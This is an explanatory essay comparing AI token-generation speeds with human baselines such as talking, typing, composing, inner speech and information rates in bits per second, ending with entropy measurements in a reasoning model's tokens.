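A model's generation speed is a rate of output, so its closest human equivalents are talking and writing speeds. Talking is faster. The range of 120 to 200 words per minute that Steinhardt took from Rayner and Clifton converts to 2.7 to 4.4 tokens per second, and other published figures fall inside it. *How productivity improves in hands-free continuous dictation tasks* puts normal speech at 125 to 150 words per minute. Suhm (1998), writing about dictation software, uses an average of 150, and De Kock, in a student thesis on entering text by voice, gives 196 for conversation. All three appear to quote their figures as background, and part of the spread may come from whether pauses are included, which lowers the rate.

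People mostly make up their sentences as they talk, so they can evidently find words and put them in order at about 3 tokens per second when they know roughly what they want to say. Conversation makes this easier, though, because speakers can repeat things, abandon a sentence halfway or plan the next remark while someone else is talking. Writing is much slower, partly because writers spend longer deciding what to say and partly because hands are slower than mouths, which has little to do with thinking speed.

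### Typing speed when copying

Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018), in *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, timed 168,960 volunteers on an online typing test. The volunteers averaged 52 words per minute (1.1 tokens per second), with a standard deviation of 20. The slowest tenth typed at less than about 26 words per minute (0.6 tokens per second) and the fastest tenth at more than about 78 (1.7). A few reached or passed 120 words per minute (2.7 tokens per second), which is at the bottom of the range for speech.

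Typing researchers count every five characters, including spaces, as one word. The average English word in Brysbaert's formula has 4.6 letters, or 5.6 characters with the space after it, so 52 of these standard words are about 46 ordinary ones. Counting ordinary words lowers the average to 1.0 tokens per second, too small a change to matter here.

The volunteers came from a commercial site that offers typing tests and courses, so they wanted to test or improve their typing. Most were young, 68% were in the United States and 72% had taken a typing course. About 406,000 people started the test and fewer than half finished it. The general public may well type more slowly. In *How do people type on mobile devices?*, Palin, Feit and colleagues found an average of 36 words per minute (0.8 tokens per second) among 37,370 volunteers typing on phones.

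Both studies measured copying. Dhakal and colleagues told people to read a sentence, memorise it and then type it as quickly and accurately as they could, and they timed each sentence from the first keypress to the last. The result mainly measures hand speed, because it excludes reading time and nobody had to compose anything. Fast and slow typists held each key down for about the same time, but the fast ones pressed a new key every 120 milliseconds on average and the slow ones every 480. Most of the fast typists also pressed the next key before releasing the last one for 40 to 70% of their keystrokes, which slow typists hardly ever did.

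### Copying compared with composing

In 1999, Karat and colleagues had people copy excerpts from novels and write their own replies to set prompts. People copied at 33 words per minute (0.7 tokens per second) and composed at 19 (0.4 tokens per second), according to a summary of typical human speeds by Bailey, a human-factors specialist.

The difference gives a rough estimate of how much time went on thinking:

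seconds per word when composing = seconds to type it + seconds spent only on thinking

Composing at 19 words per minute, these people took 3.2 seconds per word. Typing at 33 words per minute accounts for 1.8 of those seconds, which leaves 1.3 seconds of thought. If they could have typed instantly, they would have composed at about 45 words per minute, or 1.0 tokens per second. Typing twice as fast would have raised their composing rate to only 27 words per minute.

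The estimate of 45 words per minute is probably too high. People think while they type, and some of that thinking would still take time if typing were instant. The copying time also includes glances at the original, which someone composing doesn't need. But retyping lowers the estimate, because a writer who deletes a sentence has spent time typing words that aren't counted.

The gap between copying and composing speeds is smaller when the writing takes less thought. In *Complementing Text Entry Evaluations with a Composition Task*, Vertanen and Kristensson (2014) recruited 200 people online to copy short emails and to make up short messages, such as a birthday greeting to a colleague. They found that people could invent messages with "only modest reductions in entry rates". A birthday greeting takes little thought, though, and entry rates can exclude any thinking done before the first keypress.

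### Pauses and bursts

Keystroke-logging software records the time of every keypress, so researchers can see where a writer stops. Rønneberg, Torrance and colleagues (2022), in *The process-disruption hypothesis*, describe writing as a series of stages: finding something to say, arranging it into a sentence, retrieving the spellings and moving the fingers. Each stage can start on the next piece of text while later stages are still working on the previous one, so a competent writer with easy material rarely has to stop. When any stage falls behind, typing slows or pauses.

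Competent adult writers typically leave 150 to 250 milliseconds between letters within a word and 250 to 400 before the first letter of a new one. At those intervals, an average English word and its space take 0.9 to 1.6 seconds, or 39 to 64 words per minute. Dhakal and colleagues' volunteers copied text at close to this speed. People composing text therefore seem to type about as fast as people copying it, except during longer pauses, which bring their average speed down.

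Researchers usually count a gap of more than two seconds as a pause and call the text between two pauses a burst. Some also use a much lower threshold, such as the 200 milliseconds in *Envisioning multilingualism in source-based writing in L1, L2, and L3*, to catch short delays that are longer than a finger needs to reach the next key. *From product scoring to online language processing* explains that a pause in the middle of a clause may mean the writer is searching for a word, while one between sentences may mean the writer is checking the argument or planning the next step. Burst length is harder to interpret because a long burst can come from fluent thought, stock phrases or a decision to leave corrections until later.

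A keystroke log records when a writer stopped, but not how much they were thinking. Pauses are also a poor guide to the quality of the finished text. Rønneberg and colleagues logged 101 Norwegian children, about 12 years old, as they wrote essays. Children who were quicker at finding keys, spelling words and typing a memorised sentence also composed more fluently, so typing and spelling skills do limit how fluently beginners write. But fluency made almost no difference to the quality of the essays. An earlier study they review found no correlation between pauses and quality ratings among university students writing in a second language.

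### Composing by voice

Dictation is a more direct test of whether typing limits composing speed, because people speak faster than they type. If they compose much faster by voice than by keyboard, typing was slowing them down, and a baseline taken from typed text is too low. Little or no difference would mean that thought limits their speed.

Early studies of dictation found low overall speeds mostly because people had to correct the software's mistakes. According to Bailey's summary, people dictated to the software of the late 1990s at about 105 words per minute, but with corrections included, new users managed only 14 when copying and 8 when composing, which is less than half the rate for composing at a keyboard. In Larson and Mowatt's *Speech Error Correction* (2003), 12 people dictated a short passage from a western in 53 seconds on average, at 102 words per minute. Correcting it took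 another nine minutes and lowered the rate to 10 words per minute, though Larson and Mowatt had deliberately used a poor microphone to produce more errors.

In *Experiments with a Full-Speed Speech-Driven Word Processor*, Murray, Arnott and colleagues had a person transcribe the speech on a machine-shorthand keyboard, which should have avoided most of these errors. People still composed at only 7.9 words per minute, and only 38% of the words they spoke ended up in the finished document. They must therefore have spoken about 21 words per minute, averaged over the whole task. This is a small fraction of normal talking speed, so how fast they could talk can't have been the constraint. Some of the delay may have come from the primitive editing commands, and some from deciding what to say.

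More recent software makes the comparison fairer. *Comparing Smartphone Speech Recognition and Touchscreen Typing for Composition and Transcription* (Foley, Casiez and Vogel, 2020) tested 28 people writing sentences on a phone, both by typing and by dictating. Each person saw three pictures, such as a boy, a boat and a cat, and made up one sensible sentence connecting them. At least a day later, the same people copied sentences of similar length, half of which they had written themselves.

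| Seconds per sentence | Copying | Composing | Added by composing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing: before the first input | 1.2 | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| Typing: from first input to last | 15.8 | 23.9 | 8.1 |
| **Typing: total** | **16.9** | **29.2** | **12.3** |
| Dictation: before the first input | 1.8 | 11.0 | 9.1 |
| Dictation: from first input to last | 5.7 | 8.2 | 2.4 |
| **Dictation: total, with a 1.7-second software delay** | **9.3** | **20.8** | **11.6** |

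Dictation reduced the total time by 45% for copying but by only 29% for composing. It saved about the same amount of time on both, roughly eight seconds per sentence, because composing a sentence instead of copying it added about 12 seconds whether people typed or spoke (last column). Dictation therefore left the thinking time almost unchanged.

People who typed did most of their thinking as they wrote, while those who dictated did most of it before they started. Several participants said dictation took more mental effort because they had to have the sentence ready before speaking. Of the 28 participants, 27 preferred dictation for copying, but for composing, 14 preferred typing and 12 preferred dictation.

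The average sentence had 58 characters, or 11.6 standard words. Twelve seconds of thought for that many words is 58 words per minute, or 1.3 tokens per second. This is close to the 1.0 estimated from Karat's figures, which came from a different task, on full-sized keyboards, two decades earlier. The 12 seconds include working out what the pictures show. Both estimates are for easy material, and a single sentence about a boy and a cat doesn't require planning an argument.

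Typing and thinking therefore both limit how fast people compose, and better typists spend a smaller share of the time typing. Dictation made people on phones about 40% faster at composing. But someone who typed at 90 words per minute, the average for the fastest tenth in Dhakal and colleagues' study, would need about 8 seconds to type the sentence instead of 16. With the same thinking time, composing it would take about 21 seconds in total, and dictation would save no time.

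### Production rates as a human baseline

The table gives the main rates in tokens per second. Its composing rates are for the whole task. Foley and colleagues report higher composing rates, 35 words per minute for typing and 117 for dictation, but those seem to leave out the time before the first input.

| Activity | Words per minute | Tokens per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking | 120–200 | 2.7–4.4 | Rayner and Clifton |
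| Copying, keyboard | 52 | 1.1 | Dhakal and colleagues |
| Copying, phone | 36 | 0.8 | Palin and colleagues |
| Copying, keyboard, 1999 | 33 | 0.7 | Karat and colleagues, from Bailey |
| Composing one sentence by dictation, phone | 33 | 0.7 | Calculated from Foley and colleagues |
| Composing one sentence by typing, phone | 24 | 0.5 | Calculated from Foley and colleagues |
| Composing replies, keyboard, 1999 | 19 | 0.4 | Karat and colleagues, from Bailey |
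| Composing by voice with a human transcriber | 7.9 | 0.2 | Murray and colleagues |

Copying speed is the easiest of these to measure, but it is the weakest baseline for thought because it depends on the keyboard and on practice, and a person can copy a sentence without thinking about its meaning. If a model's speed is divided by a typing speed, much of the resulting ratio comes from the model not having to move fingers.

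Composing rates are a better match for what a model does, since both the person and the model are producing new text. But a person does some of their thinking during pauses, while a reasoning model writes its thinking out as reasoning tokens. In the earlier example, a model writes 2,700 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer at 100 tokens per second, which takes 30 seconds. A person composing at 19 words per minute would need about 12 minutes to write an answer of that length, so the model is 24 times as fast. Dividing the model's 100 tokens per second by the person's 0.42 gives a ratio of 237 instead, because it counts all of the model's thinking as output and none of the person's.

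So the composing rate is a fair baseline for how fast a model delivers finished text, including reasoning time. Talking speed is better suited to a model that answers at once, without reasoning tokens, as a person does in conversation. A person speaking at 150 words per minute produces 3.3 tokens per second, and a model writing 100 tokens per second is 30 times as fast.

Neither rate measures how fast a person thinks during the pauses. The 1.0 to 1.3 tokens per second calculated above excludes typing time but counts only the words that reached the page. Someone who considers three versions of a sentence and writes down one has thought of more words than these timings include.

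## Self-reports and silent-counting experiments on inner speech

Researchers can't hear inner speech, so they can't time it directly and have to rely on what people report. The implied rates range from about 3 to more than 90 tokens per second, mostly because researchers have counted different things as words.

### Korba's two word counts

Steinhardt and Epoch AI both took their human baseline from one experiment. In *The Rate of Inner Speech*, Korba (1990) had people solve verbal problems silently while electrodes recorded the activity of their speech muscles. Participants then reported the inner speech they had used on each problem, which consisted of fragments rather than sentences. Korba called the number of words in these fragments the elliptical word count. Participants then expanded the fragments into a full statement of how they had solved the problem, and the number of words in that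 statement was the extended word count.

The extended count is more than 4,000 words per minute, or 89 tokens per second. Steinhardt's forecast, *What will GPT-2030 look like*, gives about 4,200 words per minute (93 tokens per second) for the extended count and 380 (8.4 tokens per second) for the elliptical count. He dates the source paper to 2016, about 25 years too late.

Suppose someone solves a problem in five seconds. At 380 words per minute, they would report about 32 words of inner speech. At 4,200, their full statement would be 350 words long, which takes more than two minutes to say aloud. They would have composed most of those 350 words afterwards, to explain what the fragments of inner speech had meant. If they explained the same solution in 700 words, the calculated rate would double, even though they had thought no faster.

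The elliptical count is a better measure because it is meant to include only words that occurred while the person was solving the problem. But it depends on memory. People may forget fragments, which would make the rate too low, or tidy up their account by adding words they never thought, which would make it too high.

Korba recorded muscle activity to see whether it correlated with the reported rates. Speech muscles respond to silent speech. In *Labial EMG activity during wilful inner speech and during auditory verbal hallucinations*, 23 healthy people had more lip-muscle activity when they read silently or made up definitions in their heads than when they relaxed. Activity in an arm muscle stayed the same, so general tension doesn't explain the result. This signal helps confirm that someone is talking silently, but it can't show how many words they have said, so the rate still depends on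 their own report.

### Timing silent sentences

A more direct method is to time people as they say a whole sentence to themselves. Asking them how fast they talk in their heads doesn't settle much. *The Pace of Inner Speech* (Schwitzgebel, 2006) describes reports collected by the psychologist Russell Hurlburt, who gives people beepers to carry and asks what was in their minds when the beeper sounded. His subjects usually said that their inner speech went at the same speed as ordinary speech, but one woman, whom he and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel interviewed together, described hers as "speeded", though not rushed. Schwitzgebel began to wonder whether the others had observed the speed or only assumed it. When he said the same sentence aloud and silently, the silent version seemed faster to him, but he thought the exercise too artificial to prove anything.

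In *The Rate of Inner Speech*, a Missouri State University master's thesis with the same title as Korba's paper, Brock (2008) had people say the first thing that came to mind, first silently and then aloud. They pressed keys to mark the start and end each time. The average durations didn't differ significantly, though some people were faster silently and others were faster aloud. The order may have hidden a small speed advantage for inner speech, because people had already made up the sentence by the time they spoke aloud.

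Brock's supervisor, Ronald Netsell, later published a similar comparison. Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel (2016), in *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions*, tested 20 adults with an average age of 24 and found that silent sentences were slightly but significantly faster than spoken ones. They attribute the difference to the time it takes to move the tongue, lips and jaw. They warn that physical measurements are needed to check the self-timed results. Nobody else can tell when a silent sentence has ended, and a person who expects inner speech to be fast may press the key early. According to Brock, most people seem to expect this.

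Memory research provides some evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's sense of time. People who hold a list of words in mind usually rehearse it silently, and without rehearsal the words fade within a second or two. *Inner Speech*, a review by Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015), describes a well-known effect: people remember fewer words if the words take longer to say aloud. This makes sense if silent rehearsal takes roughly as long as speaking. If inner speech ran at 4,200 words per minute, a person could rehearse five words in 0.07 seconds, and the length of the words would hardly matter.

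### Counting silently

One of Schwitzgebel's readers suggested having people recite something they knew by heart, such as the alphabet, silently and aloud. Schwitzgebel liked the idea and proposed interrupting them now and then to ask how far they had got. Twenty years later, Kuwamizu, Watanabe and colleagues did something similar with numbers in *Dissociable pupil-linked arousal during overt and inner speech* (2026). They wanted to know whether pupils widen during inner speech as they do during talking, and used the counts to check that people were following the instructions.

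In each of three experiments, Japanese-speaking volunteers counted for 45 seconds at a time, sometimes aloud and sometimes silently, and reported the last number they reached. They counted from one in the first experiment, in phrases such as "one cat, two cats" in the second, and in steps of two, three or four in the third.

| Task | People | Mean final number, silent | Mean final number, aloud | Difference when silent | Statistically significant? |
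|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting from one | 23 | 46.9 | 45.2 | +4% | No |
| Counting in phrases | 27 | 33.6 | 29.7 | +13% | Yes |
| Counting in steps | 30 | 100.4 | 101.7 | −1% | No |

The volunteers in the first experiment counted at a leisurely pace of about one number per second. The results therefore show how inner speech compares with talking when people choose their own speed, not how fast inner speech can go. The difference between the two was significant only for phrases, which took an average of 1.52 seconds aloud and 1.34 silently. This fits the explanation Netsell and colleagues gave, because phrases take more mouth movement than bare numbers. In the third experiment, people had to do a sum before each number, and the sums probably set the pace. The table gives the number they reached, which is about three times as high as the count of numbers they said.

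People who counted faster aloud also reported counting faster in their heads, with rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.92. Kuwamizu and colleagues take this as indirect evidence that people did count silently. It isn't conclusive, because each person did both versions several times and could have based their reports of silent counting on the numbers they had reached aloud.

Applying the largest difference, 13%, to a speaking rate of 120 to 200 words per minute gives a rate for inner speech in full sentences of about 136 to 226 words per minute, or 3.0 to 5.0 tokens per second. This is roughly half the rate of Korba's fragments and a few per cent of the extended count.

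This is less certain for everyday inner speech. Kuwamizu and colleagues point out that counting on instruction is repetitive and has little meaning or emotion. They also cite a brain-scanning experiment by Hurlburt's group, in which instructed and spontaneous inner speech had opposite effects on activity in a region that processes sound.

### What a fragment stands for

Netsell and colleagues timed expanded inner speech, in which people say full sentences to themselves. Korba's extended count has a similar name, but it is based on full sentences that nobody had said silently while solving the problem.

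The distinction between expanded and condensed inner speech goes back to a disagreement about where inner speech comes from. John B. Watson, the founder of behaviourism, thought it was ordinary speech that had grown quieter until it was silent. If he was right, people should use about as many words in their heads as they do aloud. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky thought that children turn conversations with adults into conversations with themselves, and that the language changes in the process. A thinker already knows the topic and doesn't need to name it, and single words pick up private associations. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough give the example of someone thinking the word "interview" before a job interview, when it can include worry, hope and the need to prepare.

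Fernyhough later proposed that inner speech is condensed by default and expands when people are under stress or have to think hard. If so, 380 words per minute may be too high a baseline for difficult work. A researcher stuck on a proof would talk silently in something closer to full sentences, at 3 to 5 tokens per second, and use faster fragments for easier thoughts.

Grandchamp, Rapin and colleagues (2019), in *The ConDialInt Model*, explain the difference between expanded and condensed inner speech by how far the brain gets in preparing to speak. A speaker decides what to express, finds words and grammar for it, plans the mouth movements and then makes them. In expanded inner speech, this process stops just before the movements, while in condensed inner speech it stops earlier, sometimes before there is a sentence or even a word.

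Experiments with silent tongue-twisters offer some evidence about whether inner speech includes planning the mouth's movements. People notice slips in their inner speech, and these slips tend to produce real words, so "reef" turns into "leaf" more readily than "wreath" turns into "leath". Slips made aloud also tend to swap sounds that the mouth makes in similar ways. Oppenheim and Dell didn't find this tendency in silent slips, which suggests that people skip planning movements when they speak silently, but another group did. Grandchamp and colleagues conclude that people can catch errors both when planning movements and when choosing words.

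A condensed thought such as "interview" could count as one word or, written out in full, as fifty. The argument for fifty is that the person clearly had more in mind than a noun, especially if the thought led them to iron a shirt. Grandchamp and colleagues quote one theorist's view that key words can carry "large numbers of words or their possible meanings". On the other view, the word only refers to things the person remembers or feels, and those should not be counted as part of it.

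The second view is safer for counting words. The worry and the hope may be fully present in the person's mind without being in words, and a paraphrase of them has no correct length. The same standard should apply to models. A model's short note to itself, such as "try induction", would also take several sentences to explain, and nobody counts those sentences as tokens the model wrote.

The extended count can still serve as a rough measure of content. A model that always spelled out in full what a person thinks in fragments would have to write about 93 tokens per second to keep up. Epoch AI's second estimate, 28 to 278 tokens per second, similarly counts the tokens a model needs to do a person's work rather than the words the person thinks.

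### How often people talk to themselves

All these rates apply only while someone is talking silently. To turn one of them into a rate for a whole day, we also need to know how much of the day that is:

average words per minute = words per minute during inner speech × share of time spent in inner speech

Hurlburt, Heavey and Kelsey (2013), in *Toward a Phenomenology of Inner Speaking*, studied how inner speech occurs in ordinary life using Descriptive Experience Sampling. Participants carry a beeper through a normal day and, at about six random beeps, note what was in their mind just before the sound. Interviewers go through the notes with them within 24 hours. Participants repeat the procedure over several days because they get better at describing their experience with practice.

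Hurlburt and colleagues found inner speech at many of these moments but not all, and some people had far more of it than others. It most often sounded like the person's own voice, with natural intonation. One woman who had just noticed a restaurant was silently saying "Thai food!", and another was telling herself that her little toe was ugly. Of the six examples that open the paper, five are complete sentences, and none is longer than six words.

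These examples were chosen for their simplicity, so they may not be typical, but complete sentences in a natural voice don't fit well with the idea that inner speech is condensed by default. Perhaps very condensed thoughts have lost their sound, so people may not report them as speech. The examples also suggest that inner speech comes in short bursts. At 170 words per minute, a six-word sentence takes about two seconds, and a person may then say nothing more to themselves for some time.

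People seem to overestimate how often they talk to themselves. Hurlburt and colleagues describe a typical first interview in which someone starts by reporting what they were "saying" to themselves, then changes this to "thinking", and finally isn't sure whether there were any words. The same person would probably have reported inner speech on a questionnaire. People reconstructing how they solved a problem might also report words that never occurred, which is a reason to doubt Korba's elliptical count. However, Alderson-Day and Fernyhough note that the beeper method's long, repeated interviews may change the experiences people describe.

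The share of time a person spends in inner speech affects their average output as much as the rate does. If a person talked silently for a fifth of the working day, an illustrative figure, an average of 8.4 tokens per second would fall to 1.7, which happens to be Aschenbrenner's baseline. The 240,000 tokens in Epoch AI's working day would fall to about 49,000, and the number of workers equivalent to OpenAI's output would be five times as large. At the 3 to 5 tokens per second of full silent sentences, the average would be only 0.6 to 1.0.

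### Thinking without words

Some people report little or no inner speech. Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024), in *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, proposed the name "anendophasia" for a lack of inner speech and tested whether it affects what people can do. They recruited 46 people who reported little inner speech and 47 who reported a lot, all from a pool of 1,037 who had filled in a questionnaire about their thinking. The two groups were similar in age and education.

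In a memory test, people saw five words one after another and typed them in order. With words that neither sounded nor looked alike, the group with more inner speech got an average of 4.2 right and the group with less got 3.7. The group with less inner speech also found it harder to judge whether the names of two pictured objects rhymed. The groups showed no detectable difference in switching between adding and subtracting three, or in telling whether two silhouettes of cats or dogs were identical.

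The group with less inner speech did worse on tasks that depended on remembering or comparing words. Nedergaard and Lupyan did not find that it did worse on the other tasks, but they may have missed small differences, since their samples could reliably detect only medium to large effects. The people in this group scored low on a questionnaire, which doesn't mean that they had no inner speech.

Researchers also block inner speech by having people say something else, such as the days of the week, over and over. This makes it harder to remember words, while tapping out a spatial pattern makes it harder to remember where things are. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough cite such results as support for the theory that people have separate short-term stores for words and for visual and spatial information. A person who mentally rotates a shape or plans a route may therefore do much of that thinking outside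 the verbal store.

Nedergaard and Lupyan describe earlier experiments in which people had more trouble alternating between adding and subtracting when their inner speech was blocked. The trouble disappeared if a symbol or colour showed them which to do next. In this task, people seem to have used inner speech to remind themselves what came next, and could do the sums without it.

Hurlburt also describes "unsymbolized thinking", in which a person has a definite thought but isn't aware of any words or images. Grandchamp and colleagues note that some theorists regard this as the most condensed form of inner speech, in which only the meaning is left. Others would say that it isn't speech at all. The disagreement doesn't affect the calculation, because there are no words to count in either case.

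None of this shows that people could work out a long proof without using language at any stage. The tasks were short and simple, and language may help with thinking without people noticing. Sokolov (1972), in *Electrical Activity of the Speech Musculature in Concrete Thinking*, examined the speech muscles during thinking about visible material as well as during verbal thinking. But muscle activity during a thought doesn't mean that the thought consists of words, or that the words come at 380 a minute.

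A words-per-minute figure therefore measures only the verbal part of thinking, and the speedup ratio becomes absurd when that part is small. Two people might do the same sums in the same time, even if one talks silently for only 1% of that time and the other talks silently throughout, both at 380 words per minute. A model writing 100 tokens per second would be nearly 1,200 times as fast as the first person, who averages 0.08 tokens per second, but only 12 times as fast as the second, whose average is 100 times as high.

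## Estimates of human speed in bits per second

Bits, the units of information theory, measure how much uncertainty a choice removes, whether someone is choosing a word, a chess move or a key on a keyboard. They therefore suit wordless thinking better than a word count does. Bits also account for how predictable a word is. After "the United", the word "States" adds almost no information, yet a word count gives it the same weight as a word nobody could have guessed. The number of bits in a text also doesn't depend on the tokenizer, since splitting the same text into more tokens leaves fewer bits in each.

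### Entropy and bits per token

Entropy measures how uncertain a choice is before anyone makes it. If the options have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Suppose four words could come next in a sentence. If they are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits, which is the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find the right one. If one word has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is only 0.24 bits, because a reader would nearly always guess correctly.

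If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each character of English text would carry 4.8 bits. Characters carry less than this because the preceding text makes them much easier to guess. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that each carries only about 1 bit. An English token has about four characters, so it carries about 4 bits on average.

### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) reviewed nearly a century of measurements and concluded that people perceive, act and think at about 10 bits per second. They start from a specific task, which determines which differences in behaviour count. For typing, they count which keys are pressed and ignore millisecond differences in timing, which don't change the text.

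Their main example is a skilled typist copying a manuscript:

120 words per minute × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character ÷ 60 = 10 bits per second

Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that such a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. That is 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

At 4 bits per token, 10 bits per second is 2.5 tokens per second. Converting 120 words per minute directly gives 2.7, a small difference caused by rounding the length of a word. Shannon's estimate doesn't affect the result, because the typist's bits per second and the bits per token are both proportional to it. If English carried 2 bits per character, the typist would produce 20 bits per second, but each token would carry 8 bits, so the result would still be 2.5.

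For typing, the calculation only converts a fast typist's speed into bits per second. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador described the limit to Scientific American as "roughly the pace of casual typing or conversation", but few people type at 120 words per minute. The average volunteer in Dhakal and colleagues' typing test typed 52 words per minute, or 4.3 bits per second. By the same method, someone composing replies at 19 words per minute produces only 1.6 bits per second, even though they also have to think of the words.

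Tasks without language are more informative, because Shannon's estimate doesn't cancel out of the conversion. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solve it without looking. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorising one means storing about 65 bits, which one record holder did in about 5.5 seconds. A shuffled deck of cards has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, and a champion memorised one in 12.74 seconds. The table uses 4 bits per token to convert these and other rates from Zheng and Meister's survey into tokens.

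| Task | Bits per second | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 | 1.2 |
| Responding to one of several lights | about 5 | 1.3 |
| Copying text at a keyboard | 10 | 2.5 |
| Moving the forearm quickly between targets | 10–12 | 2.5–3.0 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 | 3.0 |
| Listening to English narration | about 13 | 3.3 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 | 4.4 |
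| Reading English | 28–45 | 7–11 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 | 7.5–12.5 |

The highest of these rates is ten times the lowest. That range is acceptable for Zheng and Meister's purpose, which is to explain why human behaviour uses only one bit for every 100 million that the senses take in, but a speedup ratio needs a more precise baseline. The memory and cubing rates also come from champions, so they are closer to upper limits than to averages.

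Some of the estimates are less precise than they appear. Zheng and Meister calculate the reading rate from eye movements, assuming that a reader takes in 7 to 9 letters every 200 to 250 milliseconds, or about 300 to 480 words per minute. Brysbaert's measured average of 238 words per minute gives 22 bits per second instead. Zheng and Meister also give about 7 bits per second for Tetris, but their assumptions imply 16 to 21, because they allow 36 possible placements for a piece, or 5.2 bits, and top players place three or four pieces a second.

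Still, the memory, cubing and reaction tasks fall between 1.2 and 4.4 tokens per second, which overlaps with the measured rates for talking. This is some evidence that people don't make choices much faster when they don't have to produce words. Zheng and Meister also argue that people follow only one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another, which supports comparing a person with a single model stream.

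### Objections to the figure

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called Zheng and Meister's findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but objected that the brain also handles unconscious processes such as walking, and that including them could give much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information*, 2025). He and Pruszynski then published a two-page article in *Nature Neuroscience*, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025). The biologist Peter Cook cites it in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate* (2026) as an example of resistance to Zheng and Meister's claim.

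Zheng and Meister's original paper discusses unconscious processing mostly as a form of learning. It gives the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual systems adapted to a range of about 40 degrees of orientation instead of 180. Learning this perfectly takes only log₂(180 ÷ 40), or about 2 bits. The example doesn't cover walking, which requires constant small corrections from many muscles. Zheng and Meister's definition excludes such corrections because it counts variations that don't affect the task as noise.

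*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) explains that under this definition, the 10 bits per second include only decisions, not the control of the movements that carry them out. A few times per second, someone solving a Rubik's cube decides which face to turn. Turning it involves positioning the fingers, stabilising the grip and correcting by touch, and the spinal cord and cerebellum handle much of this.

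Counting only decisions is right for a comparison with a language model. A count of everything the brain does between decisions would have to be compared with all the arithmetic a model does between tokens, and neither count would measure the rate of thinking in tokens.

It matters more whether people think faster than they can express their thoughts. Zheng and Meister use the term "Musk illusion" for the belief that they do, after Elon Musk's complaint that fingers are too slow for communicating with computers. They predict that he would still communicate at about 10 bits per second through a brain implant. Their best evidence is that blindfolded cubers spend about as long inspecting the cube as turning it. If hands were the main constraint, inspection should take a much smaller share of the time.

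Jiang is more cautious, because all existing measurements come from people using their bodies to respond. He writes that the size of any faster inner stream "remains an empirical question". The cubing result doesn't settle the question either, because a competitor who memorises a cube isn't coming up with new ideas. A faster stream would support a higher baseline, such as the 8.4 tokens per second from Korba's fragments of inner speech, or about 34 bits per second at 4 bits per token.

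### Thirty-nine bits per second of speech

The best argument for using bits comes from comparing languages. *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) found that 17 spoken languages each convey about 39 bits per second. The languages range from 5 to 8 bits per syllable, according to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*. At 39 bits per second, that works out to 7.8 syllables per second for the least dense language and 4.9 for the densest. Speech rates therefore vary less across languages in bits than in syllables, which suggests that the flow of information limits speakers more than mouth movement does.

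At 4 bits per token, 39 bits per second is 9.8 tokens per second, about three times the 3.3 tokens per second of someone speaking English at 150 words per minute. The 39 bits per second and the 4 bits per token assume different amounts of context, so dividing one by the other overstates the speaker's token rate.

A syllable is hard to guess without much context. CNRS describes 5 bits as a choice among 32 possible syllables, but a listener who has followed the whole conversation can often rule out most of them. Zheng and Meister point out that the figure of 39 bits per second still includes much of this redundancy, and that Coupé and colleagues acknowledge the true rate is lower. Shannon's estimate of 1 bit per character accounts for much more of what a reader can predict from the preceding text.

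Speech at 150 words per minute is about 14 characters per second when transcribed, including spaces. At Shannon's estimate of about one bit per character, it carries about 14 bits per second. To carry 39 bits per second, the same speech would need 2.8 bits per character, or about 11 bits per token. At 11 bits per token, 39 bits per second is about 3.5 tokens per second, which is close to the ordinary speaking rate.

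Zheng and Meister's survey mixes estimates that assume different amounts of context. It lists about 13 bits per second for listening to English and 39 for speaking, although a listener hears the same words that the speaker says. Converting bits per second to tokens per second works only if the bits per second and the bits per token assume the same context. For ordinary text, the bits then cancel, and the result is the original words-per-minute rate expressed in tokens.

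### Entropy in a model's reasoning

Researchers can calculate a model's entropy directly, because the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave the reasoning model Qwen3-8B problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and calculated the entropy of more than a million tokens in its responses. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and a fifth were above 0.672. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual in machine learning, 0.672 is 0.97 bits. Four-fifths of the tokens would then have less than 1 bit of entropy each, far below the 4 bits of an average English token.

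The tokens with the lowest entropy were mostly word endings and pieces of code or formulas. Those with the highest included "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", which often come where an argument could change direction. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy add almost nothing to the total entropy.

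Wang and colleagues tested whether the uncertain (high-entropy) tokens mattered more. Making the model's choices more random only at these tokens improved its scores, while doing so at the other tokens could produce nonsense. They also trained models on only the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy. Compared with training on all tokens, this worked about as well for the 8-billion-parameter model and raised a 32-billion-parameter model's AIME 2025 score by 11 points. Training on only the other four-fifths made performance much worse.

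A model's speed could be measured in these uncertain choices. If its reasoning tokens averaged half a bit each, an illustrative figure, then at 100 tokens per second it would produce 50 bits per second, five times Zheng and Meister's human rate. At 4 bits per token, its speed would be 40 times the human rate.

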